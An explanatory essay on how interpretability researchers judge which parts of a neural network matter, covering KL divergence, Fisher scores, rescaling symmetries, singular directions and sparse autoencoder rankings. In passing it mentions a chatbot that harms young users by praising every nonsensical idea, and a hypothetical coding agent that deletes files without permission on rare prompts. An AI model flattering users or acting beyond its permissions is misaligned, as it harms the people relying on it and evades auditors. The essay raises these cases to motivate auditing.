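# How to Tell What Matters from Noise Inside a Neural Network

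## What it means to ask which parts of a network matter

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a long calculation governed by adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training makes small, repeated changes to the weights to improve the network's predictions on example text, so no engineer writes down what a given weight is for. To produce an explanation that a person can follow, a researcher has to work backwards from the trained weights and leave most of them out.

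Researchers who leave out parts of a network need a rule for choosing which parts to leave out. An importance measure provides one by scoring each component on how much it matters. A component is any part of a network that a researcher can score, from a single weight or neuron up to a feature, which is a direction or unit that responds to one recognisable property of the input. Researchers use or are discussing several importance measures, and these can rank the same components in opposite orders.

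### From text to probabilities and back

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a block of neurons, which works on each position separately. The heads and the block of neurons each compute a new vector and add it to the existing one, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Activations are the values that the neurons, heads and residual stream have when the model processes a particular text.

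After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the next-token distribution, a set of probabilities that sum to one. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. One complete continuation produced by this loop is called a rollout.

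An activation early in the text can influence what comes later in two ways. Attention heads at later positions can use it directly. It can also change which token the program draws, and that token becomes part of the input to everything after it.

Suppose someone asks a model when a train will arrive if it leaves at 2:40 pm and the journey takes 95 minutes. The model restates the departure time, writes two sentences on how the railways brought standard time to Britain, then returns to the sum and correctly answers 4:15 pm. The two sentences about railways are a tangent, meaning text that leaves the main topic and later returns to it. Suppose also that one neuron in the model, the railway neuron, makes the remark about standard time more likely to start, and another, the carrying neuron, helps turn 135 minutes past two into a quarter past four. It is not obvious which of them a simplified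 account of the model should keep.

### Changing a component and measuring the difference

To find out what depends on a component, researchers usually run the network twice on the same text, once intact and once with the component altered, and compare the results. The alteration is called an intervention. The crudest intervention removes the component by setting its activation to zero. Gentler ones replace the activation with its average over many texts or with its value on a different text.

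To compare two next-token distributions, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the intact network gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the altered network gives it $q_i$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

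Two outcomes are enough to see it work. (The numbers here are invented.) At the point where the tangent may begin, say that only two tokens have any real chance: "Railways", which opens the remark, and "Adding", which opens the sum. The intact network gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With the railway neuron removed, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx 1.66 - 0.30 = 1.36 \text{ nats}.$$

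Swapping the two distributions would give about 1.15, so their order matters. The convention assumed here puts the intact network's distribution first.

At the point where the arrival time appears, if each time is a single token, the intact network gives 0.9 to "4:15" and 0.1 to "3:15", the answer that results from losing an hour in the sum. Removing the carrying neuron changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, a divergence of about 0.23 nats. By this measure, the railway neuron is six times as important as the carrying neuron. But if the remark doesn't affect the sum, removing the railway neuron leaves the rate of wrong answers at one in ten, while removing the carrying neuron raises it to four in ten.

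### The problem as a LessWrong commenter put it

*Renormalization Redux*, a post published on the forum LessWrong in early 2025, proposes borrowing a family of techniques from physics for leaving out unimportant detail at each scale of description. One commenter, a self-described computer scientist who dabbles in physics, replied that they had been trying to approximate neural networks with Taylor expansions, which are sums of successively finer correction terms, but kept failing to make progress. Such an expansion can provide as much detail as anyone wants, but it provides no reason to stop adding terms. The commenter traced the problem to a short argument with four claims.

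The argument starts from the claim that eliminating noise requires deciding what really matters. This is nearly true by definition, since noise is always relative to something. An animal's fur pattern, for example, is noise when the task is to tell cats from dogs but signal when it is to name the breed. A reader of *Renormalization Roadmap*, a related post from March 2025, described what a network throws away as irrelevant "w.r.t. the target function".

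The claim that nobody has a principled way to make this decision purely from within the network is much more contestable. The train example gives a reason to take it seriously, because the 1.36 nats and the unchanged error rate are both facts about the same neuron in the same network, and the weights provide no basis for ranking one above the other. Someone could reply that the weights are not arbitrary, because training produced them, and that whatever training preserves is therefore important to some degree. That reply has force, but it relies on the training objective and the training data, which are not part of the finished network.

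The commenter grants that the effect on token predictions is the closest available substitute, but claims that even this counts too many unimportant parameters as important. If the text goes off on a tangent and then returns to the main topic, "maybe that tangent didn't matter", and an approximation could discard whatever produced it. The railway neuron is such a case. The commenter is right to say "maybe", because whether the tangent matters depends on who uses the text. The remark about standard time is padding for a traveller who only wants the arrival time, but it has consequences for a pupil who copies it into an essay and for a company that pays by the token.

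The commenter's remaining claim is about sampling and is offered as a simplified version of the objection about tangents. After computing the probabilities, the program draws a token and feeds it back in, which in effect connects the network's last layer to its first through a step that is not differentiable. This is a problem for the many importance measures that use the derivative of an output with respect to an activation to estimate what a small change in that activation would do, because this takes less computation than removing components one at a time. For example, the program might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and pick "Railways" whenever the number is below 0.8. If the number is 0.5, lowering the probability from 0.80 to 0.79 changes nothing. If it is 0.795, the same change swaps the token, and the two sentences that would have followed disappear. With the random number held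 fixed, the derivative is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jump.

Sampling prevents us from taking a derivative through any single rollout, but the average result over all possible rollouts varies smoothly with the probabilities. Reinforcement learning has long relied on estimators of that average's derivative. These estimators are noisy, so they need many rollouts.

The commenter goes on to say that people really want to know a network's impact in real-world scenarios, but is rather pessimistic about studying it. The commenter argues that a network's main consequences are hard to notice and, even once noticed, hard to capture in a measurable toy model. With such a model, elaborate interpretability techniques might no longer be needed. The commenter's example is a chatbot that harms young users by praising every nonsensical idea they bring to it, a problem anyone can understand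 by reading the conversations. That seems right for behaviour that has already been observed. It is less convincing for behaviour that appears only under rare conditions, where there may be no conversations to read yet and where examining the network's internals would be most useful.

### Five choices behind every score

The train example produced two rankings from one network because the two calculations differed in their settings. There are five such settings, and a general formula for the score of a component $c$ has a place for four of them:

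$$I(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,d\big(R_h(x),\,R_h^{(c)}(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of input texts, $R$ is the readout (the quantity in which the effect is measured), $h$ is the horizon (how far past the intervention the researcher follows the effect), the superscript $(c)$ marks the run in which the researcher intervenes on the component, and $d$ is a way to compare two readouts, such as KL divergence. The fifth setting is the threshold $\tau$ that $I(c)$ must exceed for the simplified account to keep $c$. Some scores, such as the size of a weight, involve no experiment, but they are hard to interpret except as predictions of what an experiment like this would find.

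The choice of inputs can determine whether a neuron appears to matter. The railway neuron presumably scores near zero on questions about cookery, and the carrying neuron scores near zero on any timetable question where the minutes stay within the hour. Averaging also lowers the scores of neurons that are rarely needed. If only one question in a hundred requires a carry, the carrying neuron's score falls from 0.23 nats to 0.0023, although the neuron matters just as much as before on the questions that need it.

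The choice of intervention matters because removing a neuron and replacing its activation measure different things. Suppose a neuron's activation is always close to 2, whatever the text. Setting it to zero may severely damage the output, because later layers receive a value that never occurred in training. Replacing it with its average changes almost nothing. The first result shows that the network depends on having a constant there, and the second shows that the neuron carries hardly any information about the particular text, so a single score captures only one of these facts.

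Readout and horizon are separate choices, but they are easy to confuse because a longer horizon usually comes with a different readout. A researcher who looks only at the next step can read either the token probabilities or the activations of a later layer. If they follow the text to its end, they can read either the final answer or the probability of every token along the way. For the railway neuron, the measured effect depends mostly on the horizon. The effect is large at one token, absent for the arrival time, and possibly present again when the horizon extends to the pupil's essay, so importance does not have to fade steadily as the horizon grows.

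The threshold tends to get the least discussion. In the train example, a threshold of 0.1 nats keeps both neurons, while a threshold of 0.5 nats keeps the railway neuron and discards the one that does the arithmetic. Physicists who remove a troublesome part of a calculation have to name their cutoff and can be asked to justify it. Another commenter on *Renormalization Redux*, a field theorist, asked what the equivalent was for AI interpretability. One reply called the question of the relevant scales the main point of the proposal and said that more work was needed to relate the candidate cutoffs to each other.

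### What a simplified account can lose

Researchers cannot avoid these choices by describing everything. *Renormalization Redux* observes that many different interactions between features can lead from an input to the same output. It adds that the number of these pathways grows very quickly in causal scrubbing, a method that tests an explanation by replacing the activations it treats as irrelevant. Every usable account of a model is therefore partial. A circuit diagram shows only a few components, and a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a short list of features, does not reproduce those activations completely.

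Whether the omissions are harmless depends on how well the five choices fit the account's purpose. Suppose a component in a coding agent acts on one prompt in ten thousand, where it shifts the next-token distribution by one nat and tips the agent into deleting files without permission. Averaged over ordinary prompts, it scores 0.0001 nats, which is below almost any threshold high enough to keep the explanation readable. An explanation that left the component out would still score very well on its own measure, but an auditor who relied on it would find nothing about deleted files.

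There are five competing views on how to make these choices. On the next-token view, a component matters to the extent that changing it changes the next-token distribution. On the outcome view, the only effects that count are changes in a chosen summary of the completed rollout, such as the final answer or the action taken. On the internal view, a component matters if the rest of the network uses it, even if the effect doesn't show in the output on a given occasion. On the training view, what matters is what training keeps in place, because the process that built the network is the best evidence of what its parts are for. On the scale view, what matters is whatever keeps its influence as the description becomes coarser. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes this as the search for a "scale-dependent notion of feature relevance".

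## Why size and variance inside a network do not show importance

Under any of these five views, researchers have to choose what to measure before they can score anything. Many methods for pruning, which means shrinking a network by deleting parts of it, rank components by numbers that are already at hand, such as how large a weight is or how much a neuron's activation varies from one text to another. These numbers do not show importance, because researchers can change them enormously while the network still computes exactly the same function. Ranking by variance has some basis, since a neuron whose activation never changes cannot help to tell one text from another.

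### Same function, different sizes

A common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and outputs the total $z$ if it is positive and zero if it is not. The neuron's outgoing weights determine how much of that output each neuron in the next layer receives. Now multiply the incoming weights and the bias by 10, and divide the outgoing weights by 10. The total becomes $10z$, and because $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, an outgoing weight $w$ passes on

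$$\frac{w}{10}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10z) = w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z),$$

which is what it passed on before. The function is unchanged for every input. The neuron's activation, however, is 10 times as large, and its variance, which is an average of squared deviations, is 100 times as large. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines the operation for any positive factor. Each neuron can have a factor of its own, so a determined prankster could put the variances of all the active neurons in any order.

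Many recent language models instead use gated neurons, which apply the nonlinearity to one of two totals and then multiply the two. Scaling the other total up and the outgoing weights down by an equal factor leaves the function unchanged for the same reason.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) measured how rescaling affects variance-based pruning, which deletes the units whose activations vary least. Asiaee took a small image classifier with 256 units in its second-to-last layer, multiplied each unit's activation by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor to compensate. Asiaee then used variance to select half of the units to keep in the original network and half in the rescaled one. The overlap between the two selections (units in both divided by units in either) averaged 0.35, about the same as the one-third expected from two random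 halves. Multiplying each unit's variance by the sum of its squared outgoing weights fixes the problem, because the effects of rescaling on the two quantities cancel. With that score, the two selections were identical in every trial.

Nobody rescales networks like this in practice, and on trained networks without rescaling, plain variance did almost as well as the corrected score. When Asiaee kept half of the classifier's units and swapped activations between images, the reduced network predicted the same class as the full one 67.5% of the time with the corrected score and 66.6% with plain variance. So variance can be a decent guess when training leaves the neurons on comparable scales, but the function the network computes doesn't guarantee that it will.

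The residual stream can also be rotated without changing the network's outputs. An orthogonal matrix $Q$ rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, and its transpose $Q^\top$ undoes it. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by $Q$, the stream holds $Qh$ instead of $h$. Replacing every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WQ^\top$ then gives the same result as before, because $WQ^\top Qh = Wh$. If two uncorrelated coordinates of the stream had variances of 9 and 1, a rotation by 45 degrees gives both a variance of 5. Judged by variance, one coordinate was nine times as important as the other before the rotation and equally important after it, even though the outputs are the same.

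The complication is normalisation, a step in which most transformers rescale the residual stream before a block reads it. The type called RMSNorm computes

$$N(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2/d + \varepsilon}},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A rotation preserves the length $\|h\|$, so $N(Qh) = Q\,N(h)$ and the readers can still undo it. RMSNorm usually comes with a learned multiplier for each coordinate, which one has to merge into the reading matrices first. *SliceGPT* (2024) states this invariance as a theorem and uses it to compress language models. The embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same rotation, as *ARO* (2026) points out. The nonlinearity inside a block is no obstacle, because the reading matrix cancels the rotation before the neurons receive anything, a point that *Output-aware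 Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes explicitly.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies where the rotation fails. LayerNorm, an older type of normalisation, also subtracts the average over the coordinates, so it permits only rotations that keep the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ fixed or reverse it. *SliceGPT* avoids this restriction by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. General rotations do not work at all in networks that normalise a block's output, with a separate multiplier for each coordinate, before adding it to the stream.

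A score based on the raw size of weights or activations describes the parametrisation, which is the particular set of weights used to express the function. Two researchers could express the same function with different weights and reach opposite conclusions about which parts to discard.

### Axes that come from the optimiser

One reply is that the weights could have been different, but training produced these ones. Developers train most language models with Adam, an optimiser (a rule for updating the weights) that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. Because Adam does this separately for each weight, its behaviour depends on the axes of the parameter space. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that rotating the parameter space made Adam train a language model with 124 million parameters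 less well.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, isolated the effect by training two copies of a small transformer that differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. Only the product of a head's query and key matrices determines how strongly it attends from one position to another, so rotating both matrices by the same $Q$ doesn't change the network's output. Both copies learned to add numbers modulo 47 from the same data in the same order. After one Adam step, their outputs differed by four orders of magnitude more than those of copies that started a tiny perturbation apart. By the end of training, their query–key products differed by 56%. Under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the rotated copies stayed as close to each other as the perturbed ones did.

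This shows that the axes of an Adam-trained network are not arbitrary, which is a good reason to look for meaningful features along them. The reason is weaker for networks trained with Muon, a newer optimiser whose updates rotate along with the weights. Adam's dependence on the axes might explain why one coordinate holds a clean feature, but it doesn't explain why a coordinate with a variance of 9 should matter more than one with a variance of 1. Rotating the finished network also removes the preferred axes without changing the function it computes.

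### Singular values and the consequence spectrum

Someone who accepts the whole argument from symmetry can still build scores using only quantities that the symmetries leave unchanged, of which there are many. Asiaee's corrected variance is one. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes several algorithms based on another, the product of a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, which rescaling cannot change. For matrices, the natural candidates are singular values. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular input directions that a matrix maps to perpendicular outputs, and gives the factor by which the matrix stretches each one. Rotating the residual stream changes the directions but preserves the factors. The same holds for composed maps such as the product of a head's query and key matrices.

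Size and variance describe the function a network computes, but they don't necessarily show which parts are important. Low-rank compression, for example, keeps the directions with the largest singular values and deletes the rest. This is based on the assumption that a direction that barely moves the logits barely matters. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested whether such measures show importance at the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into logits.

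The train example shows how this assumption can fail. At the point where the tangent may begin, the intact model gives "Railways" a probability of 0.8 and "Adding" 0.2. Lowering the logit of "Railways" by 0.5 and raising that of "Adding" by 0.5 reduces the probability of "Railways" to about 0.6, a KL divergence of roughly 0.10 nats. The same two changes to a pair of tokens with probabilities of one in a million each produce practically no divergence. Only logit differences between plausible tokens affect the divergence much, and a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of implausible tokens.

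Xu's analysis puts two measures side by side. If a change to the final hidden state alters the logit of token $t$ by $\delta_t$ (with the average change over the vocabulary subtracted), then

$$D = \sum_t \delta_t^2, \qquad F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t p_t\,\big(\delta_t - \bar\delta\big)^2, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_t p_t\,\delta_t .$$

The logit distance $D$ gives every token the same weight. The Fisher term $F$ weights tokens by their probability $p_t$ and approximates the KL divergence when the change is small. Xu sorted the singular directions from largest to smallest, divided them into twenty equal bands, and computed for each band $b$

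$$C_b = \frac{F_b / D_b}{F_{\text{random}} / D_{\text{random}}},$$

with each quantity summed over many texts and the denominator taken from randomly chosen sets of directions of the same number. The values of $C_b$ form the consequence spectrum. A value of 1 means that moving the logits by a given amount within the band changes the prediction as much as it does in random directions. Along any single direction, the singular value multiplies every $\delta_t$ equally, so it cancels from $F/D$. A high $C_b$ therefore reflects which tokens a band separates and not how strongly the unembedding stretches it.

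The experiment covered ten open-weight models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. For 1,024 web texts, Xu replaced the part of the final state that lay in one band with its average over other texts. $C_b$ stayed between about 0.5 and 2 across most of the spectrum, then rose steeply over the last few bands and peaked in the last one in every model. Xu also compared changes in the last band with random changes of the same length. The last-band changes had 0.09 to 0.29 times the logit distance of the random ones, but their effects on the prediction and on the loss (the negative log probability of the actual next token) were on average several times as large. They changed the model's most probable token in 25 to 48% of texts, compared with 10 to 29% for random changes.

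The train example seems to suggest the right explanation. Xu measured how much of the difference between the two leading candidates lay in each band, relative to the difference between two random tokens. On a logarithmic scale, this quantity correlated with the consequence spectrum at 0.95 to 0.98. The unembedding stretches these directions little because most tokens hardly differ along them, but the few in contention often differ.

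Deleting the fifth of directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than deleting a random fifth, while deleting a fifth chosen by average Fisher term raised it by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random deletion.

Large singular values can still matter. In nine of the ten models, removing the band with the largest values did at least as much damage as removing the last band, because it moved the logits so far. A method that chooses what to delete by its effect on the logits of real texts, and so accounts for how the states vary, beat the Fisher ranking in nine models. The evidence is therefore against using singular values alone. Xu also examined only the last step of the network, where nothing downstream can compensate for a change, and judged importance by next-token prediction. The result shows that an invariant size can rank directions badly by that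 standard, but doesn't establish whether the standard is right.

### One dominant direction

Rotating the residual stream changes how variance is divided among the coordinates, but not the total variance or the share along the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance. Researchers usually use rotation-invariant measures of variance to evaluate sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools for finding features.

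The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$, with one number for each feature and only a few of them nonzero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero number by that feature's direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + S(z),$$

where $S$ is a penalty on using too many features. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest entries of $z$. Because the first term is a squared distance, the autoencoder learns first of all to reproduce whatever varies most. (End-to-end sparse autoencoders, whose training targets the network's output instead, belong to the next-token view.)

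Massive activations show how badly size and variance can mislead about importance. These are extremely large values that many language models produce in a few coordinates at a few positions, often the first token. They attract attention to those positions more or less regardless of the text's content. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that massive activations put between 70 and 99.9% of all variance along the first principal component in the middle layers of the ten models they studied.

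The usual score for a sparse autoencoder is the fraction of variance that it leaves unexplained. If the first component holds a share $w$ of the variance, this fraction splits into

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

Autoencoders reproduce the first component almost perfectly, so the total unexplained fraction of variance, $U_{\text{total}}$, is close to $(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$. When $w$, the first component's share of the variance, is close to 1, this total is tiny even if the rest is reconstructed poorly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the reported score was 99.96% of variance explained, but the same autoencoders left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, about 890 times the total unexplained fraction.

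The distortion of feature rankings is more surprising, because Delisle and Tan ranked features by intervention. They set one feature to zero in the reconstruction and recorded how much the model's loss rose. When they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, in five of the models an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no counterpart. For 50 features picked at random, the figure was 19 to 27.

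Suppose the first component has the value 100 and an autoencoder has to reproduce the two-dimensional vector $(100, 0)$. A single feature pointing along the first axis would do it. So would two features pointing in the directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with an activation of 83.3, because their second coordinates cancel. Removing either feature changes the reconstruction to roughly $(50, -67)$ or $(50, 67)$, with a large false signal in a coordinate that should be zero. The loss jumps and the feature looks vital, although the pair was only one of countless ways to split the same component. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of a top-ranked feature that lay outside the first component, they reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage in the four models they checked.

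The result depends on the intervention, as it did for the neuron with a constant activation. In the small model GPT-2, about 5% of top features recurred in a second run when the intervention set a feature's activation to zero. The share rose to 83% when the intervention instead used another value that the feature takes when active. The same change raised the share to only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract the first component from the activations before training the autoencoder, then add it back to the reconstruction so that the model still receives it. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the first component fell by up to a third. For an existing autoencoder, an option that takes less compute is to leave the features that partly point along the component (1–4% of the total) out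 of the ranking. On GPT-2, this reduced the average loss increase from removing a top-50 feature from 0.097 to 0.013 nats, which suggests roughly how much of the original ranking came from broken cancellations.

A test that doesn't depend on retraining modestly supports the same conclusion. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five of its top-ranked features. With the original ranking, they never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the correction that needs less compute, they succeeded in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. The two Gemma models they tested, where the first component holds 70 to 78% of the variance, did not have the ranking problem. Many published autoencoders also largely avoid the distorted reconstruction score, because their developers normalised the activations or left out the extreme ones.

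Other researchers have found that deleting the weights that produce massive activations can cripple a model, so the first component is not noise. It matters to the network's operation but carries little information about the particular text, and its share of the variance does not indicate either fact.

### The variance that remains

If reconstruction scores can hide a third of the ordinary variance, we need to know whether the missing part, which researchers call dark matter, is useful information or just noise that the autoencoder has filtered out. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) tested this in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using published autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Delisle and Tan found that the total error and the error outside the first component were nearly equal in the collections these autoencoders come from, so massive activations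 probably don't explain the results.

The error left after an autoencoder reconstructed an activation was partly predictable, which random noise should not be. A linear formula using only the original activation predicted 70 to 95% of the token-to-token variation in the error's size. A linear map predicted 15 to 72% of the error vector itself, depending on the autoencoder. Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

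Engels and colleagues then separated the error into the part that the linear map predicts and the nonlinear remainder. Widening the autoencoder without letting it use more features at once shrank the linear part, presumably because it learned features that the smaller version had missed. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size. The nonlinear part was also somewhat harder to decompose. A new autoencoder trained on it left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and produced slightly less interpretable features.

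Removing noise should also not hurt predictions, so the experimenters added each part of the remainder back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost accuracy in predicting the next token returned. Each part restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size. By this measure, the remainder contains things that matter, and the nonlinear part matters about as much for its size as the rest.

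The nonlinear part may not come entirely from the language model. The autoencoder's own output predicted half of its variance, but Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading because they computed the nonlinear part from that same output. The published version of their paper proposes that some of the remainder is "introduced error", which the autoencoder adds to the activation.

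## The view that what matters is what changes the next-token prediction

Engels and colleagues could not tell from the activations alone whether the missing variance mattered, so they checked how well the model predicted the next token. Under the next-token view, this check defines whether the variance matters.

The main argument for this view is that a language model produces only next-token distributions. Readers and programs receive only the tokens drawn from them. If removing a component leaves every distribution unchanged, it cannot change what the model writes or does.

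The argument extends to small effects. Let $P$ be the intact model's distribution over complete rollouts and $Q$ the altered model's. The chain rule for KL divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t\,\|\,Q_t)\Big],$$

where $P_t$ and $Q_t$ are the two models' next-token distributions at step $t$ after the same text, and the average runs over rollouts from the intact model. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then says that no outcome's probability can change by more than $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. If removing a component shifts the predictions by an average of 0.000001 nats per token, the total over 1,000 tokens is 0.001 nats, and no outcome becomes more than about 2.2 percentage points more or less likely. That includes outcomes nobody thought of measuring. The guarantee works in one direction only, because a large effect on predictions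 may come to nothing later, as it can with a tangent.

The measure is also practical because it takes two runs of the network per text and no human judgement of what counts as a good answer. Every effect is measured in nats, so a researcher can compare a neuron with an attention head or a single weight. Rescaling neurons can put their raw variances in any order, but it doesn't change the effect of removing them.

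### From KL divergence to half a variance

Removing millions of components one at a time takes too much computation, so researchers often approximate the KL divergence instead. Suppose that removing a component subtracts $a_i$ from the logit of token $i$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_p[a] + \ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-a}\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(a),$$

where the subscript means that each token counts in proportion to the intact model's probability for it. The approximation is good when the contributions are small. Averaged over many texts, the left side is the component's KL score and the right side its Fisher score, which is the same quantity as the Fisher term in Xu's consequence spectrum.

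Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model given the text "The capital of Australia is" assigns a probability of 0.70 to "Canberra", 0.29 to "Sydney" and 0.01 to "located". Three components add the following amounts to the logits.

| Component | Canberra | Sydney | located | Sum of squares | Half the variance | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.114 |
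| B | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| C | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

For component A, the weighted average contribution is $0.70(0.5) - 0.29(0.5) = 0.205$ and the weighted average square is 0.2475. The variance is therefore $0.2475 - 0.205^2 \approx 0.205$, and half of it is 0.103 nats. Component B changes a single token's logit by twice as much, but that token's probability is close to zero, so the prediction barely changes. Component C raises every logit equally, which cancels when the model converts logits into probabilities. Ranking the three components by the size of their contributions therefore gives the reverse of their order by effect on the prediction.

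Some evidence suggests that the whole distribution is a better readout than the probability of a single token. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) scored each token in a prompt by how strongly it could move the final hidden state in the direction to which the distribution is most sensitive. To test the scores, they blanked out the top 5, 10 or 20% of tokens and measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell. Across six models and two datasets, this score generally matched or beat methods that had access to the correct token, which it never used. The test favours the next-token view because it also measures the next token's probability, but it suggests that scoring tokens without specifying a target works about as well.

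### Interference weights in a one-layer model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) is the most detailed application of the Fisher score. It scores every direct connection in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, to try to find out which connections carry out something the model has learned and which are side effects of compression.

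The side effects arise because the model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. The direct effect of one token on the logit of another is the dot product of two vectors in that stream. Only about 2.1 million numbers determine these effects for all of the roughly 16.8 million pairs of tokens, so training cannot set each connection between tokens separately. Strengthening one connection can also strengthen an unrelated one. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

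To examine the connections individually, they multiplied out the matrices between each pair of units. The units were tokens, positions, output logits and the 4,096 features of a transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce what the block of neurons computes. The resulting products are called virtual weights, and the model's 2.9 million parameters yielded about 331 million of them.

Each virtual weight can have two scores. Its effectiveness is the Fisher score, which measures how far it moves the predictions. For a weight $w$ that carries a source activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, this reduces to

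$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

so a large weight scores low if token $j$ is never plausible when the source is active. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when someone removes it. At a single position, removal changes the loss by

$$\Delta\ell = \ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,j \text{ comes next}\,].$$

With a positive weight and source activation, the first term is negative, and only the second can make the weight helpful.

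In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN", although none of the three paths that feed the prediction ranks "E" first. The top-ranked token is " Mrs" for the direct path from the current token, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the block of neurons. Only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three. The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The second term of the formula is therefore always zero for this weight, and the weight raises the loss whenever it has any effect. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible capitalised endings.

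Raw size is sometimes a good guide to what matters. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promote the opening bytes of Chinese characters and are very helpful for prediction. A feature that responds to newlines in code is harder to interpret. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but position also reaches it through attention, and the two almost cancel. The most effective inputs include negative weights from other whitespace tokens, which stop the feature from responding to those tokens in the same code.

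Turner and colleagues found no clear split between effective and ineffective weights. Among the weights from "IN" to the logits, effectiveness varies over ten orders of magnitude without a gap, so setting a threshold means choosing a level of precision. Effectiveness also doesn't fully separate helpful weights from harmful ones. In a feature for the ends of French words, some of the most harmful weights are mixed in with helpful ones at high effectiveness. But in a sample of 1,111 weights from the whole model, only helpful weights reached the highest scores, and in each family of weights, the most effective helpful ones scored at least ten times higher than any harmful weight.

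They then deleted virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss on new text by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But performance was much worse with only 1% left, roughly as many numbers as the original model has. Deleting the smallest weights first did much more damage for the same number of deletions.

A second sample, of 7,765 weights, suggests why the model doesn't shrink further. In that sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%. Even 2.4% of 331 million is about 8 million connections, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. These estimates also add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together may have a different effect.

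Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would help much and suspect that the choice of units is the problem. A model can have many important connections between tokens and features but few between some other set of units. The transcoder still has features that respond to several unrelated things, and its reconstruction error passes through the model unscored. Helpfulness takes a lot of compute to calculate even for a model this small, and the Fisher score doesn't extend easily to frontier models for every type of connection. A virtual weight is a product of shared matrices, so deleting one from the original network is usually impossible.

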